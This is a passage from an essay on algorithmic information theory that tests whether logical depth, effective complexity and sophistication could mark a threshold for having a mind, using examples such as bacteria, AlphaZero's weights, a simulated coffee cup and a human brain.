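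A flask of sterile nutrient illustrates Bennett's slow growth law. The second law of thermodynamics allows the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture without a seed, but this is extremely unlikely. With a single seed bacterium, it happens quickly. On Bennett's account, the first bacterium already contains nearly all the culture's depth, and its descendants add very little.

Bennett rejects several other measures of organisation because they don't behave this way. Free energy, the energy a system has available to do work, falls when the bacteria multiply, and a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body. A more promising measure is the information shared by distant parts of an object, meaning the number of bits saved by describing the parts together. Two cells from opposite ends of an animal contain the same genome, and Bennett estimates that they share at least a hundred million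 bits. But pulverising a piece of glass with a hammer also creates shared information, and does so in an instant. The broken surfaces match atom by atom, so two samples of the powder share an amount of information proportional to the area of matching surface. Copying a solution of random DNA molecules and stirring it also leaves different samples sharing information, so two spoonfuls have less than twice the entropy of one.

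Another rival, thermodynamic depth, measures the dissipation in an object's actual history. Bennett says that an igneous rock would score high on it, but the rock has little logical depth if a computer can quickly simulate its long, uneventful ageing.

### Fossils, beer cans and dead bodies

Bennett also considers defining complexity by what an object can do, such as grow, reproduce or adapt. He decides against this because a dead body, a book or a fossil does nothing and still seems complex. He wants a measure that scores such objects highly, as depth does. A fossil is plausible only as the by-product of a long evolution, and even a microscopic one can be evidence of a history of any length. This is useful in a measure of organisation, but it means depth can't be sufficient for a mind.

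The problem extends to ordinary objects. Bennett found the pull-tab of a beer can outside his hotel, and he argued that such an improbable object makes the ground it lies on nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. When the physicist Joel Lebowitz asked after his talk how the tab compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett answered that the palace is deeper, "but maybe not much".

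A cutoff low enough to count the brewery's employees as minds would therefore probably count the tab as one too. Bennett grants that the comparison depends on the computer. A machine that runs many processes at once can simulate the rest of a civilisation in the time it takes to simulate the part that leads to the tab. A machine that does one thing at a time needs longer, so the civilisation has greater depth on that machine. But most of the extra depth comes from adding up the separate activities of many people, and one brain contributes little of it.

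A mind can also disappear without a matching fall in depth. Bennett said that bacteria are probably still deep immediately after they die, and become shallow only when they have decayed into carbon dioxide, water and so on. A human brain must be similar. A general anaesthetic can remove consciousness within minutes, but the connections that preserve evidence of the person's past stay much as they were.

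Logical depth also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Bennett describes a deep string x and a random string r of the same length. Flipping each digit of x wherever r has a 1 gives a string y. Taken alone, y is as random as r, so both are almost certainly shallow. The pair is deep, because anyone who has both strings can recover x in a single pass. If x were a complete scan of a brain and we stored r and y on separate hard drives, neither drive would have notable depth, but the two counted as one object would.

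### Whether a mind has to be deep

Depth might still be necessary for a mind, even if many mindless things have it too, but it can't be necessary for the text of a mind's program. Suppose m is the text of a program for a human mind and m is deep. The shortest description of m is incompressible, because any shorter description of it would lead to a shorter description of m. It is therefore shallow, like any other random-looking string. But if we give a computer the shortest description and have it run the output, it will reconstruct m after a long delay and then behave exactly as the mind would. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it would set off a long computation but contains no evidence that the computation has happened.

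A defender of the cutoff can reply that we should measure the state of the running system, since nothing has a mind before it runs. A learning program with short code and an empty memory is shallow when it starts and may deepen as it runs, but the slow growth law limits how quickly. If the cutoff is 10²⁰ steps, a program that started out shallow and has run for 10¹² steps can't yet be a mind, whatever it does. Turing's imagined child machine, with its little mechanism and many blank sheets, would have to run for a long time before it could qualify. A newborn baby differs because its brain grows from a genome that already carries evidence of a long evolution.

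It is hard to see why the waiting should matter. A program that notices its surroundings, learns from mistakes and pursues goals after 10¹² steps is already an agent by most definitions. Nobody has shown that a program that starts out shallow can do all this so soon, but the limit on depth does not rule it out.

A system does not always become deeper with age, either. *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (Bennett, 2018) gives the example of a simple system that follows a fixed rule. At first the system becomes deeper, because the best explanation of its present state is that it started from a simple beginning and followed the rule. After it reaches thermal equilibrium, it can run for so many steps that writing down their number takes about n bits, where n is the size of the state. Listing the state directly also takes about n bits and is much faster, so the true history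 is no longer the most plausible explanation and the system is shallow.

It would be odd to credit such a system with a mind, but for a simpler reason than its lack of depth. A system at equilibrium generally keeps no record of its past, so it can't learn or remember. The sun is not at equilibrium, but it has a similar limitation. Its ratio of hydrogen to helium records its age, but its turbulent gas probably wipes out details such as the positions of old sunspots fairly quickly.

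Depth can also suggest a history that never happened. Given enough time, random motion at equilibrium could briefly assemble a working human brain with false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. Its state would be as deep as an ordinary brain's, because depth depends on the history that a state makes plausible. Depth therefore can't exclude this case, as anyone who thinks a mind needs a real past of perceiving and learning would want.

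The best theoretical argument that depth is necessary for intelligence comes from a theorem about infinite sequences. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, call a sequence weakly useful if, roughly, it lets a computer work out a substantial share of all computable sequences within one fixed, computable time limit. They prove that every weakly useful sequence is deep. A random sequence is therefore not weakly useful, however much information it contains. In a related definition, Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large family of other deep objects quick to compute. His example is a table that lists which programs eventually stop. Chaitin's omega, a number, contains the same information in a far more compact form, but the information takes very long to extract, and omega is random and shallow.

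A mind that quickly solves a wide variety of hard problems probably needs stored results of earlier computation, and to that extent the theorem is suggestive. But a brain is finite, and its usefulness is much narrower than the theorem requires. A creature also doesn't need to solve a wide range of hard problems to have experiences.

### The weights of a self-taught chess player

The AI system AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a puzzle about information. Because the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, the finished network seems to have learned almost nothing when measured by K, yet it is large and plays better than any person.

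Some invented round numbers show how depth deals with this. Suppose the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed for the pseudorandom generator take a million bits, the finished weights take a billion bits, and training takes 10²¹ steps. One obvious program lists the weights and finishes in about a billion steps, but it is compressible by 999 million bits. Another repeats the training and is at most a million bits long. Unless there is a shortcut, the weights have a depth of about 10²¹ steps, even if we allow programs that are compressible by hundreds of millions of bits. A shortcut seems unlikely because each game depends on the weights that earlier games produced, but, as with pi, nobody can rule one out.

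Depth is a sensible measure in several cases where K is not. Untrained networks are shallow, and useless, whether their weights came from coin tosses or from a pseudorandom generator. Training makes them deep, and using real coin tosses during training changes their depth little. The tosses raise K, but the shortest program still has to repeat the training. Bennett makes the same point about the Earth, whose objects would be about as deep if pseudorandom choices had replaced every accident in its history.

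Logical depth does not measure what training achieves. Instead of training the network, we could scramble its weights 10²¹ times, feeding the result of each round into the next. With a suitable scrambling function there would again be no obvious shortcut, so the final weights would be about as deep as AlphaZero's, but the network would play chess no better than it did at the start. A chess endgame table also has some depth, because working out the correct result for every position with a few pieces left takes a long calculation from short rules. A program that uses the table only has to look up the answer.

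In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) points out that learning makes deep achievements shallow, because a system can reuse what earlier work produced. A chess novice may have to calculate at length to understand a position that an expert understands almost immediately. Sunehag defines a system's grasp as the performance it can reach at each level of work, given a fixed amount of outside information, and proposes that better grasp across a broad family of tasks amounts to greater intelligence. A system with poor grasp can still succeed through what he calls grind, which takes a lot of work.

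AlphaZero's weights and the scrambled weights embody equally long computations, but only AlphaZero's save work on every later move. Depth depends on the work that went into an object, while Sunehag's measure depends on how much work a system still has to do. Sunehag's measure seems much better suited to recognising an intelligent agent, although it is a profile across many tasks and has no cutoff.

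### Long histories and what they are evidence for

Several authors have connected depth with living things, brains or moral value. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* says life is presumably the prime example of a pattern with great depth. *Stochastic Process Turing Machines* (2024) proposes a version of depth for systems that involve chance, and lists the human brain, societies and evolution as things it would help people study. Neither suggests a threshold that separates brains from everything else.

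*The value added of organized information* (2015) connects logical depth to moral value. It responds to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed an ethics in which information has value in itself. Since everything contains some information, everything would then have some intrinsic value, so the paper distinguishes levels. It describes matter, life, minds, civil society and cultural heritage as stages, each building on the ones before and logically deeper than them, and holds that the deepest are especially valuable. Minds are only in the middle, so if depth alone determined how much something matters morally, an old cathedral might matter more than any of the people inside it, and few would accept that.

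The best argument for treating depth as a mark of mind is that every mind we know of has a long history. Evolution took billions of years to produce brains, and each brain then spends years learning. The slow growth law gives another reason to expect this, because if minds like ours are deep, no fast process could make one from simple materials without copying a mind or something else already deep.

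This correlation is real but weak, because all known minds come from one planet and share most of their history with everything else living there. An oak tree has as many years of evolution behind it as a person does. A long history might be the only way nature can produce a mind, as it is for a feather. Shallowness would then be a reason to doubt that a natural object has a mind, if we could establish that the object is shallow. We can't infer from the correlation how deep a mind has to be, because it includes no borderline cases, and we can infer little from it about a program written from scratch.

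## Effective complexity and sophistication, the length of the regular part

A full description of an object contains patterns that the object shares with many others, and details that single it out from them. Kolmogorov complexity counts both, so a litre of air can have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a brain. Effective complexity and sophistication count only the patterns. Physicists came up with effective complexity and computer scientists with sophistication, and the definitions look quite different, yet they give nearly the same number. Nobody designed either measure as a test for minds, so we have to try out that use here, as with K and depth.

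### A biased coin in two parts

Suppose a coin lands heads twice as often as tails, and somebody tosses it a million times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. About a third of the digits will be zeros. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, describe such a record in two steps. The first step gives the number of zeros, which takes about 20 bits. For the second, imagine a list, in dictionary order, of all million-digit strings with exactly that many zeros. We then only have to give the position of our record in the list. The number of bits this takes is close to a million times

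H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

where p is the share of zeros. For p = 1/3 this is 0.918, so the position takes about 918,000 bits. With overwhelming probability no description of the record is much shorter, so its K is about 918,000 too.

The list is one of several models we could have chosen for the record. The set of all million-digit strings is slightly easier to describe, but a position in it takes a million bits, 82,000 more than necessary, because this set ignores the coin's bias. We could also use a set whose only member is the record itself. The position then takes no bits, but describing the set takes 918,000. The total is as short as with the original list, but the model now includes every random detail of the tosses, which a statistician would call overfitting. Other sets fall between the list and this single-member set. They fix the number of zeros and also the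 first thousand digits, or the first ten thousand, and each bit they add to the model saves one bit on the position.

Many two-part descriptions therefore tie for the shortest total. The tie is broken in favour of the one with the shortest first part. For the biased coin, that part consists of a short fixed program and the 20 bits that give the number of zeros.

Kolmogorov presented this idea in talks in 1973 and 1974. For each number k, he considered all the sets that contain x and have a description of at most k bits, and took the logarithm of the size of the smallest one. For our record, this logarithm starts near a million, drops to 918,000 once k is large enough to specify the number of zeros, and then falls by one bit for each bit added to k. The regular part ends where this steady fall begins. Kolmogorov published little of this himself. A short abstract of the 1974 talk survives,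 but the only first-hand evidence Semenov and colleagues found of the 1973 talk, in Tallinn, is a photograph of him at the blackboard with the definition behind him.

### Effective complexity

The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd informally define the effective complexity of an entity as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". They think it matches what people mean by complexity in ordinary conversation more closely than any other quantity with that name. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) made this definition exact in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*.

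Their version uses probability distributions instead of sets. A scientist has a single string x, which some unknown process produced, and wants a theory of the process. A theory here is a distribution E that gives every possible string a probability. Its complexity K(E) is the length of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities to any accuracy we ask for, and that can also calculate the theory's entropy. The entropy, H(E), is roughly the number of bits we would still need, on average, to single out one outcome if we already knew the theory. Both numbers should be small. A theory that gives equal odds to a billion possible laws of physics takes few words to state, but it is a poor explanation of our world because it leaves so much open, and its entropy is correspondingly high. The sum is the *total information*:

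Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E)

The theory must also make x an unsurprising outcome. Ay and colleagues call x δ-typical for E if

E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1 + δ))

where δ is a small allowance. In other words, x must not be much less probable than the outcomes the theory would ordinarily produce. They prove that when x is typical for a theory, the theory's total information can't be much lower than K(x). This makes sense, because stating the theory and then picking out x with its help is one way of describing x.

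A theory counts as good if its total is at most K(x) + Δ. Here Δ is the slack parameter, which does the same job as s in logical depth. The effective complexity of x is the complexity of the simplest good theory:

ℰ(x) = min { K(E) : x is δ-typical for E and Σ(E) ≤ K(x) + Δ }

For the million tosses, the theory "independent tosses, with a two-thirds chance of heads" has a short program and an entropy of about 918,000 bits, so it is good. The theory of a fair coin is just as simple, but its entropy is a million bits, which is 82,000 over the limit. A theory that predicts this exact record with certainty has no entropy and is also good, but its complexity is 918,000 bits. The biased coin is the simplest good theory, so the effective complexity of the record is a few dozen bits plus a constant.

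### Sophistication, and why its programs must stop

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Moshe Koppel came to a similar measure by asking a different question, how much planning must have gone into a string. If an unknown source were broadcasting the string, he asked, what is "the minimal amount of intelligence we must attribute to that source"? This is the closest that early work on these two measures comes to a test for minds.

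Koppel's answer splits a description into a program and the data that the program works on. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, use a simplified form of his definition:

soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p stops on every input, prints x when given some data d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }

The slack parameter is now c and is called the significance. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of a string that repeats "10" thirteen times. The program contains the repeating pattern and the data is the number 13, so the number of repetitions counts as a detail. In another example, a record of planetary positions, the laws of gravity go into the program and the measurement errors go into the data.

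A string's sophistication gives at best a lower limit on how elaborate its origins are. A prisoner who taps the same signal on a pipe all night sends a string with almost no sophistication, so a low score is no evidence that the sender lacks a mind. A high score would show that something elaborate lies in the string's past, but the immediate sender might be a tape recorder playing it back.

The measure is useless unless p must stop on every input. Vitányi shows that if we allow any program, p can always be a universal machine. The whole description of x, including its patterns, then goes into the data, and since a universal machine has a short fixed description, every string has a sophistication of about zero. The condition excludes universal machines because they run forever on some inputs.

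The same trick works on sets. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) point out in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that a program that never had to finish listing its set could list all strings whose K is at most K(x). Specifying that set takes only about as many bits as K(x) has digits.

The measure thus has three versions, based on finite sets, on probability distributions and on programs that always stop. Vitányi found that the three agree up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. The score therefore doesn't shrink steadily as the kind of model becomes more general, but it collapses to zero in a single step when we admit the universal machine. Antunes and colleagues add effective complexity to the group. For a million-bit string, the logarithm is about 20, so the scores differ by some modest multiple of 20 bits, provided that we may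 also adjust the slack by a similar amount. For a cutoff in the millions or billions of bits, we can treat sophistication and effective complexity as one measure, although the need to adjust the slack will cause trouble.

### Almost no structure, and almost nothing else

Effective complexity is low for random strings, as intended. Ay and colleagues prove that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n, plus still smaller terms. For a million tosses of a fair coin, that is little more than 20 bits. The simplest good theory is "a million fair tosses", and nearly all of its description is the number of tosses. Strings with short programs also score low, because effective complexity can't exceed K by more than the slack. Examples include a million zeros, the first million digits of pi, an idealised crystal and a regular grid of logic gates. Mixtures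 of random and simple strings score low too. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, give the example of an incompressible string followed by an equally long run of zeros, for which a very simple model is enough.

Counting only the regular part fixes the worst failures of K. The litre of air needed nearly 10²⁴ bits, but almost all of them record the positions of the molecules. A theory of the gas needs only its composition, volume and temperature and the laws that molecules obey. Blending a brain now removes most of its score, whereas it slightly raised K. A neural network with weights set by coin tosses scores almost nothing.

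The lookup table is harder to exclude. Its K is at most slightly higher than that of the program it imitates, and the same limit applies to the length of its regular part. But the definition doesn't force the table's score well below the program's.

Random strings and simple strings both score low, but a counting argument shows that some strings score high. Consider every program shorter than 400,000 bits that lists a set of at most 2^600,000 strings and then stops. There are fewer than 2^400,000 such programs, so their sets together hold fewer than 2^1,000,000 strings. At least one string of a million bits is therefore in none of them. Let x be the first such string.

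We can find x if we know how many programs shorter than 400,000 bits eventually stop. We run them all until that many have stopped, collect the sets they produce that have at most 2^600,000 members, and take the first string that is in none of them. The number of programs that stop fits in 400,000 bits, so K(x) is at most a little more than that. Now take any set that contains x and has a description shorter than 400,000 bits. By the choice of x, this set has more than 2^600,000 members, so giving the position of x in it takes over 600,000 bits. That is about 200,000 more than a complete description of x requires, so the set isn't a good model. Every good model of x therefore takes at least 400,000 bits to describe, and nearly all of x's shortest description is regularity.

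In finer versions of the argument, Ay and colleagues prove that at every length there are strings whose effective complexity is close to that length. Vitányi gives a bound for sophistication of n − log₂ n − 2 log₂ log₂ n, up to a constant. For a million-bit string, this is about 29 bits short of the full length, ignoring the constant, so the simplest explanation of such a string is the string itself.

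Such strings are nothing like minds. According to Antunes and colleagues, highly sophisticated strings encode which shorter programs stop and which run forever. Ay and colleagues show that computing one from a short description takes an astronomical time, and to anyone without that time the string would look like coin tosses. The measure therefore gives its highest scores to objects that do nothing and that nobody could recognise, so a high score can't be sufficient for a mind.

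We can't prove that a string has high effective complexity, because effective complexity never exceeds K by more than the slack, and Chaitin's limit prevents us from proving that K is high. For a random-looking string x, we can't prove low effective complexity either. To show that "a million fair tosses" is a good theory of x, we would have to prove that K(x) is close to a million, which the same limit rules out. Vitányi cites a result that no algorithm, even given both x and K(x), can always estimate the sophistication of x to within the length of x divided by ten times the logarithm of that length. For a million-bit string, that margin is about 5,000 bits.

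### Who decides what is regular

In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister argued that an object has no single effective complexity. If a string has no physical interpretation, he said, its effective complexity is close to zero, equal to K, or arbitrary, depending on the extra criterion we use to pick out the regular part. If the string records something physical, such as measurements, the value depends on what the investigators are interested in. Céspedes and Fuentes, replying to him in *Effective Complexity* (2020), summarise his argument as saying that an object's relevant regularities are not unique, so its effective complexity isn't either, and that K is the better measure of information.

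The biased coin illustrates McAllister's complaint, since the models that tie for the shortest total have first parts of anywhere from 20 to 918,000 bits. Ay and colleagues' formal definition answers this half of the complaint by always taking the simplest good theory, which fixes the value once we choose a universal machine, δ and Δ. That rule is an extra criterion, but there is a reason for it, because any longer model of the tosses treats some of their accidents as a pattern.

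Ay and colleagues accept that effective complexity depends on which theories we are willing to consider, and they build this into the definition. Gell-Mann and Lloyd had already suggested that we may restrict those theories. Ay and colleagues give the example of a physicist looking for theories of the present state of the universe, in which the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, is about 1/137. If the physicist thinks this value needs explaining, she will accept only theories that make it likely. A colleague who regards it as an accident can use simpler theories, and will find a lower effective complexity for the same universe. Adding a restriction never lowers the effective complexity, since it leaves fewer theories to choose from. Restrictions can also come from background knowledge, as when an experimenter knows the temperature and total energy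 of the gas in a container.

Physicists accept a similar dependence in entropy. In *Simplicity and Complexity, Regularity and Randomness*, an account of a CERN colloquium, Gell-Mann, Alvarez-Gaumé and Landua (2005) note that effective complexity and entropy both depend on coarse-graining, meaning how finely we choose to describe the object. Aaronson and colleagues ask whether we are studying the picture or the eye when we blur a picture to remove what a human eye barely notices. They answer that physics usually suggests the right way to blur. Particles interact with others close to them in space, so it makes sense to average over neighbouring positions. There would be no physical reason to average over particles with similar momentum instead.

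This may be good enough for a measure of information, but not for a threshold for minds, because whether something has a mind presumably doesn't depend on what a researcher finds important. Two neuroscientists could study the same brain, and one might count the exact strength of every connection as structure while the other counts only the general wiring plan. Their scores could easily differ by a factor of thousands, and for any cutoff between the two scores, the brain would be a mind according to one neuroscientist and a mere mechanism according to the other.

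A defender's best response is to extend the argument about blurring and describe each system at the level of detail to which its own parts respond. A neuron responds to signals from other neurons but not to the position of any particular water molecule, so the molecules' positions count as incidental whatever anyone's interests are. This removes much of the freedom to choose the level of detail, but not all of it. Parts of a brain respond to one another on several scales at once, and it is unclear how many digits of a connection's strength affect the receiving neuron.

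### A few more bits of slack

The slack parameter is also a free choice, and the score can change sharply with it. Antunes and colleagues show that the sophistication of some strings drops from almost their full length to almost zero when the slack increases by a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the string's length. They also prove that a large drop can follow an increase that doesn't depend on the length, because for infinitely many strings, raising the slack from c to c plus a multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length.

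A string that scores close to its full length must have a K close to its length, because K limits its score. The set of all strings of that length is then nearly a good model, since its description is tiny and its total is only a few dozen bits too long. Once the slack Δ covers those few dozen bits, the set qualifies, and the regular part of a million-bit string can drop from nearly a million bits to about 20. Ay and colleagues remark that every string becomes simple in this way if Δ is large enough.

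Other high scorers are sturdier. The string from the counting argument keeps a score of at least 400,000 until the slack reaches almost 200,000 bits, because every simpler model of it is at least that much too long. What one would like is a measure that tells the two kinds apart, and Aaronson and colleagues describe one, called coarse sophistication. It adds the slack to the score as a penalty, and takes the lowest sum:

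csoph(x) = min over c of { c + soph_c(x) }

The fragile string now scores well under about a hundred bits, if the constants are small, and the sturdy one scores at least about 200,000. Coarse sophistication also gives a single number, which a cutoff requires. Antunes and colleagues conclude that a string's plain sophistication is really a curve, with a value for each amount of slack.

Fixing the slack at, say, 50 bits also makes the score sensitive to the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, but that shift also changes which models fall within 50 bits of K. For a fragile string, this could change the score by most of the string's length.

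The regular part may also not be a cleaned-up version of the object. Given x, a short program can find its best simple model, and another can recover x from the model and x's position in it, so x seems to hold the same information as the model and position together. But the first program may run forever on other inputs, and the model may contain information about which programs stop, which has little to do with x. Antunes and colleagues report a proposed remedy, which is to accept a model only if a short program that always stops can compute it from x. The resulting measure can be much larger than ordinary sophistication, and strings that score high on it can turn up with non-negligible probability in some random experiments. It might therefore suit real objects better, but a cutoff for one measure would not apply to the other.

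### Cream in coffee

Aaronson and colleagues tried to measure structure in practice, using a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream sits in a layer on top of the coffee, and again once the two have mixed completely. In between, the cream forms tendrils and swirls, and a description has to include their positions. Entropy rises throughout, while interesting structure seems to rise and then fall. Aaronson and colleagues think the universe follows the same course, from a smooth hot plasma through galaxies and planets to a thin, even scattering of particles.

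Their cup is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a simple rule updates step by step. Some cells start as cream and the rest as coffee, and the two mix at random. Because nobody can compute sophistication, they use a substitute they call apparent complexity. They smooth the grid so that random speckle averages out and larger shapes remain, then compress the smoothed picture and use the file size as an estimate of its K. They argue that ordinary compression software is good enough for this.

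Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette studied two versions of a model of cream mixing into coffee. They proved that the apparent complexity never becomes large if the particles don't interact. When the particles do interact, simulations showed the expected rise and fall, with a peak comparable to the width of the cup. They posed proving this as an open problem.

The experiment succeeds in measuring something that people can see and that neither entropy nor K captures. It also shows that such a measure has little to do with minds. Half-mixed coffee scores higher than layered or fully mixed coffee, but nobody thinks it is closer to having a mind. The peak score also grows with the size of the cup. If it stays comparable to the cup's width, then for any cutoff in bits, some simulated cup is wide enough to exceed it, even though nothing happens inside except mixing.

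Sophistication would not have been useful here because, as Aaronson and colleagues explain, it never becomes large for a system like this one when computing time is unlimited. The swirls count as complexity because the experimenters chose to apply smoothing.

### A genome, an operating system and a brain

We also have to make such a choice to test a cutoff on real cases. For the estimates below, we consider only models that preserve what the object does, because the unrestricted measure might give all of these objects a very low score.

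A human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so its regular part is at most about 6 billion bits. Considered purely as a string, its regularities include repeated stretches and uneven letter frequencies. Bennett's "frozen accidents" are not regularities, because an accident that happened once fits no pattern. They count as details, along with mutations that have no effect, though an organism may need some of them to survive. If we require every string in the model to produce a working human being, many of these accidents become part of the structure, and the score rises, perhaps to a substantial fraction of the 6 billion. Under either model, the genome in a flake of dead skin has the same score as the same genome in a living cell.

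Large programs reach similar figures. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has around 40 million lines and compresses to something like a billion bits. Much of it is instructions for particular hardware, and a model that preserves what the kernel does has to keep most of them. A learning program with a few thousand lines might come to less than a million bits. At a cutoff of 100 million bits, the kernel would count as a mind and the learning program would not, although only the learning program adapts to anything.

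A defender can say, as with depth, that we should measure the learning program after it has learned. Take a neural network with a billion weights of 16 bits each. Engineers routinely round such weights to 4 bits with little loss of ability. If we care only about what the network can do, then at least three quarters of its bits are details, and the regular part is at most about 4 billion bits. Nobody knows how much shorter it is. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a big gap between the theory of two-part descriptions, whose models are far from practice, and machine learning, which sometimes works well without a theoretical reason.

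These measures suit a brain better than K does, because they leave out its thermal noise and any patternless information it stores, such as a thousand random digits that its owner has memorised. They do count the ability to add numbers of any length, because the method is a regularity in how the brain responds. But many of the memories that distinguish one person from another are more like the random digits, since nobody could derive from a general rule what someone had for lunch on a particular day, or the name of a childhood friend. If we treat such facts as details and leave them out, the score mostly measures what human brains have in common, and two people with very different lives get nearly the same score. If we restrict the model so that it keeps them, the score rises back towards the brain's full storage capacity.

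The measure also counts the length of the regularities but not how much they explain. Suppose a student has learned fifty recipes for fifty kinds of equation, and then discovers one general method that replaces them all. If she forgets the recipes, the regular part of what she knows becomes shorter, although she can now solve more equations. If a longer regular part counts as closer to being a mind, she now ranks as further from being one.

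## Why nothing physical scores high on structure when time is unlimited

The large scores for the genome, the kernel and the brain came from models that had to preserve what the object does. If we allow any model, the effective complexity of each object is only a few dozen bits plus some constants. Ay and colleagues prove that a string with a higher score must have a logical depth far greater than any physical history could produce.

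### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses both versions of Kolmogorov complexity. Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program for x when the program doesn't have to mark its own end, and K(x) the length when it does. Choose any computable function f that always increases. Then, for nearly every string x:

if ℰ(x) > K(C(x)) + K(f) + K(s) + ω, then depth_s(x) > f(C(x))

Here K(C(x)) is how many bits it takes to describe the number C(x), K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, s is the slack in the definition of depth, and ω is a constant that depends on the universal machine. The slack Δ in the effective complexity must be somewhat larger than s.

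The function f can grow extremely fast even if its program is very short. Ay and colleagues suggest making f(n) a tower of powers with n copies of n. Then f(3) is 3^(3^3), or about 7.6 trillion, and f(4) has about 10¹⁵⁴ digits.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose x is not that deep. Some program at most s bits longer than the shortest one then prints x within f(C(x) + s) steps. We can run every program of up to C(x) + s bits for that many steps and collect their outputs. Because each program has a time limit, the search finishes and produces a finite set that contains x. Describing this set takes only the number C(x) + s, the function f and a short search program. The set has fewer than 2^(C(x)+s+1) members, so picking out x takes at most C(x) + s + 1 bits. The set's description and the bits that pick out x are together barely longer than the shortest program for x, so the set is a good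 model. Because its description is short, the effective complexity of x is low.

The only facts about x in this model are the length of its shortest program and a generous time limit. The model would fit a brain, a novel or a record of coin tosses equally well if their shortest programs had the same length.

### Sixty bits for a brain

Suppose we record the state of a brain in 10¹⁵ bits, Turing's highest estimate of its storage capacity. C(x) is then at most about 10¹⁵. Writing a number that size takes about 50 bits, and marking where it ends takes about 11 more, so K(C(x)) is at most about 61 bits. The terms for f, s and ω might add hundreds or thousands of bits, depending on the machine, but they are the same for a brain as for anything else.

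To score higher than this, the brain would have to be deeper than f(C(x)). A Planck-scale simulation of the universe's history takes 10²⁴⁶ operations, and the tower function passes that number at n = 4. On this scale the whole history of the universe is a fast process. By Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process that starts from something simple is extremely unlikely to produce such a deep object.

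Aaronson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about sophistication without using depth. For any short program that uses random numbers, such as their simulated coffee cup, the set of all outputs about as likely as the actual one is a good model of that output. Describing that set takes only the program and about log₂ n more bits. The output therefore has low sophistication with overwhelming probability, so the measure would not have detected the swirls in their cup.

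True randomness in physics would raise K but not sophistication, which treats the outcomes of random events as details and leaves them out.

The argument assumes that the universe began in a simple state and that a computer with a supply of random numbers could simulate its laws. If the early universe already contained a highly sophisticated string, later objects could have inherited it. We have no evidence of such a string, and it would be strange for the existence of human minds to depend on one.

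No cutoff is therefore useful. A cutoff above the limit excludes every brain and every buildable machine, and admits only strings that no physical process could be expected to make. A cutoff below it excludes almost no large object. Ay and colleagues show that an incompressible string can score up to about K(C(x)), so a record of coin tosses as long as the brain record may score just as high. The small remaining differences depend on things like the number of bits needed to state an object's size.

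They compare the limit to a phase transition, like water freezing. Below the limit, a string can have the minimum depth possible for its length, but just above it the depth is astronomically large.

### Two conditions

The theorem requires x to be "k-well-behaved", which means that

K(x) + k ≥ C(x) + K(C(x))

and the slack Δ has to be large enough to cover k. Most strings meet this condition with a small k. In fact every string meets it if k is K(C(x)) plus a constant, because K(x) can't be smaller than C(x) by more than a constant. For the brain record, the condition therefore costs at most about 61 more bits of slack.

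The theorem also assumes that we allow every model, but Ay and colleagues extend it to many restrictions on the models. This limits how far a defender of the cutoff can recover the large scores by restricting the models again. The extension requires that a program can check whether any given string satisfies the restriction, that x itself satisfies it, and that any mixture of acceptable theories is also acceptable. The limit and the slack then both rise by the length of the checking program.

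This undermines the estimate for the genome. Suppose we accept only models in which every string would grow into a working human, and a program of 100 million bits can check this by simulating an embryo's development. With enough slack, the genome's effective complexity is then at most about 100 million bits, even though the genome has 6 billion. It could be in the billions only if the checking program were that long too. With unlimited time, restricting the models can therefore raise an object's score by no more than about the length of the test the investigator supplies.

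### Measuring running time in bits

Antunes and colleagues link sophistication to depth more tightly, using the Busy Beaver function. BB(k) is the largest number of steps taken by any program of at most k bits that stops. It eventually outgrows every computable function. We can't calculate an upper bound on BB(k) for every k, because we could then tell whether any k-bit program stops by running it for that many steps, and no general method can tell us which programs stop.

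The function also works in reverse, turning a running time of t steps into the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then stops. For t = 10²⁴⁶, a program that counts to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs long enough, and it needs only a short loop and about ten bits for the number 1,000. Antunes and colleagues apply this conversion to a string's logical depth and call the result its Busy Beaver logical depth. They prove that it differs from the string's sophistication by at most a multiple of the logarithm of the string's length, if the slack can be adjusted by a similar amount. For a record of 10¹⁵ bits, the margin is some multiple of 50 bits.

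In the first half of the proof, suppose a string has a good two-part description whose program part is a million bits long. That program stops on every input, so a slightly longer program can run it on every possible data part of the right length and find the longest running time. One of those runs produces the string, so a program of little more than a million bits can run for at least as long as it takes to produce the string.

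For the other half, suppose a near-shortest program for x has k bits and finishes no later than the slowest l-bit program that stops. List the outputs of all k-bit programs in order of running time, and put a marker in the list each time an l-bit program stops. There are at most 2ˡ markers, so about l bits are enough to specify the two between which x appears. The strings between those two markers form a finite set that contains x and can serve as its model.

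A sophistication of a million bits therefore corresponds to a running time of roughly BB(1,000,000) steps, which is more than any physical process could run. A history of 10²⁴⁶ steps has almost no sophistication.

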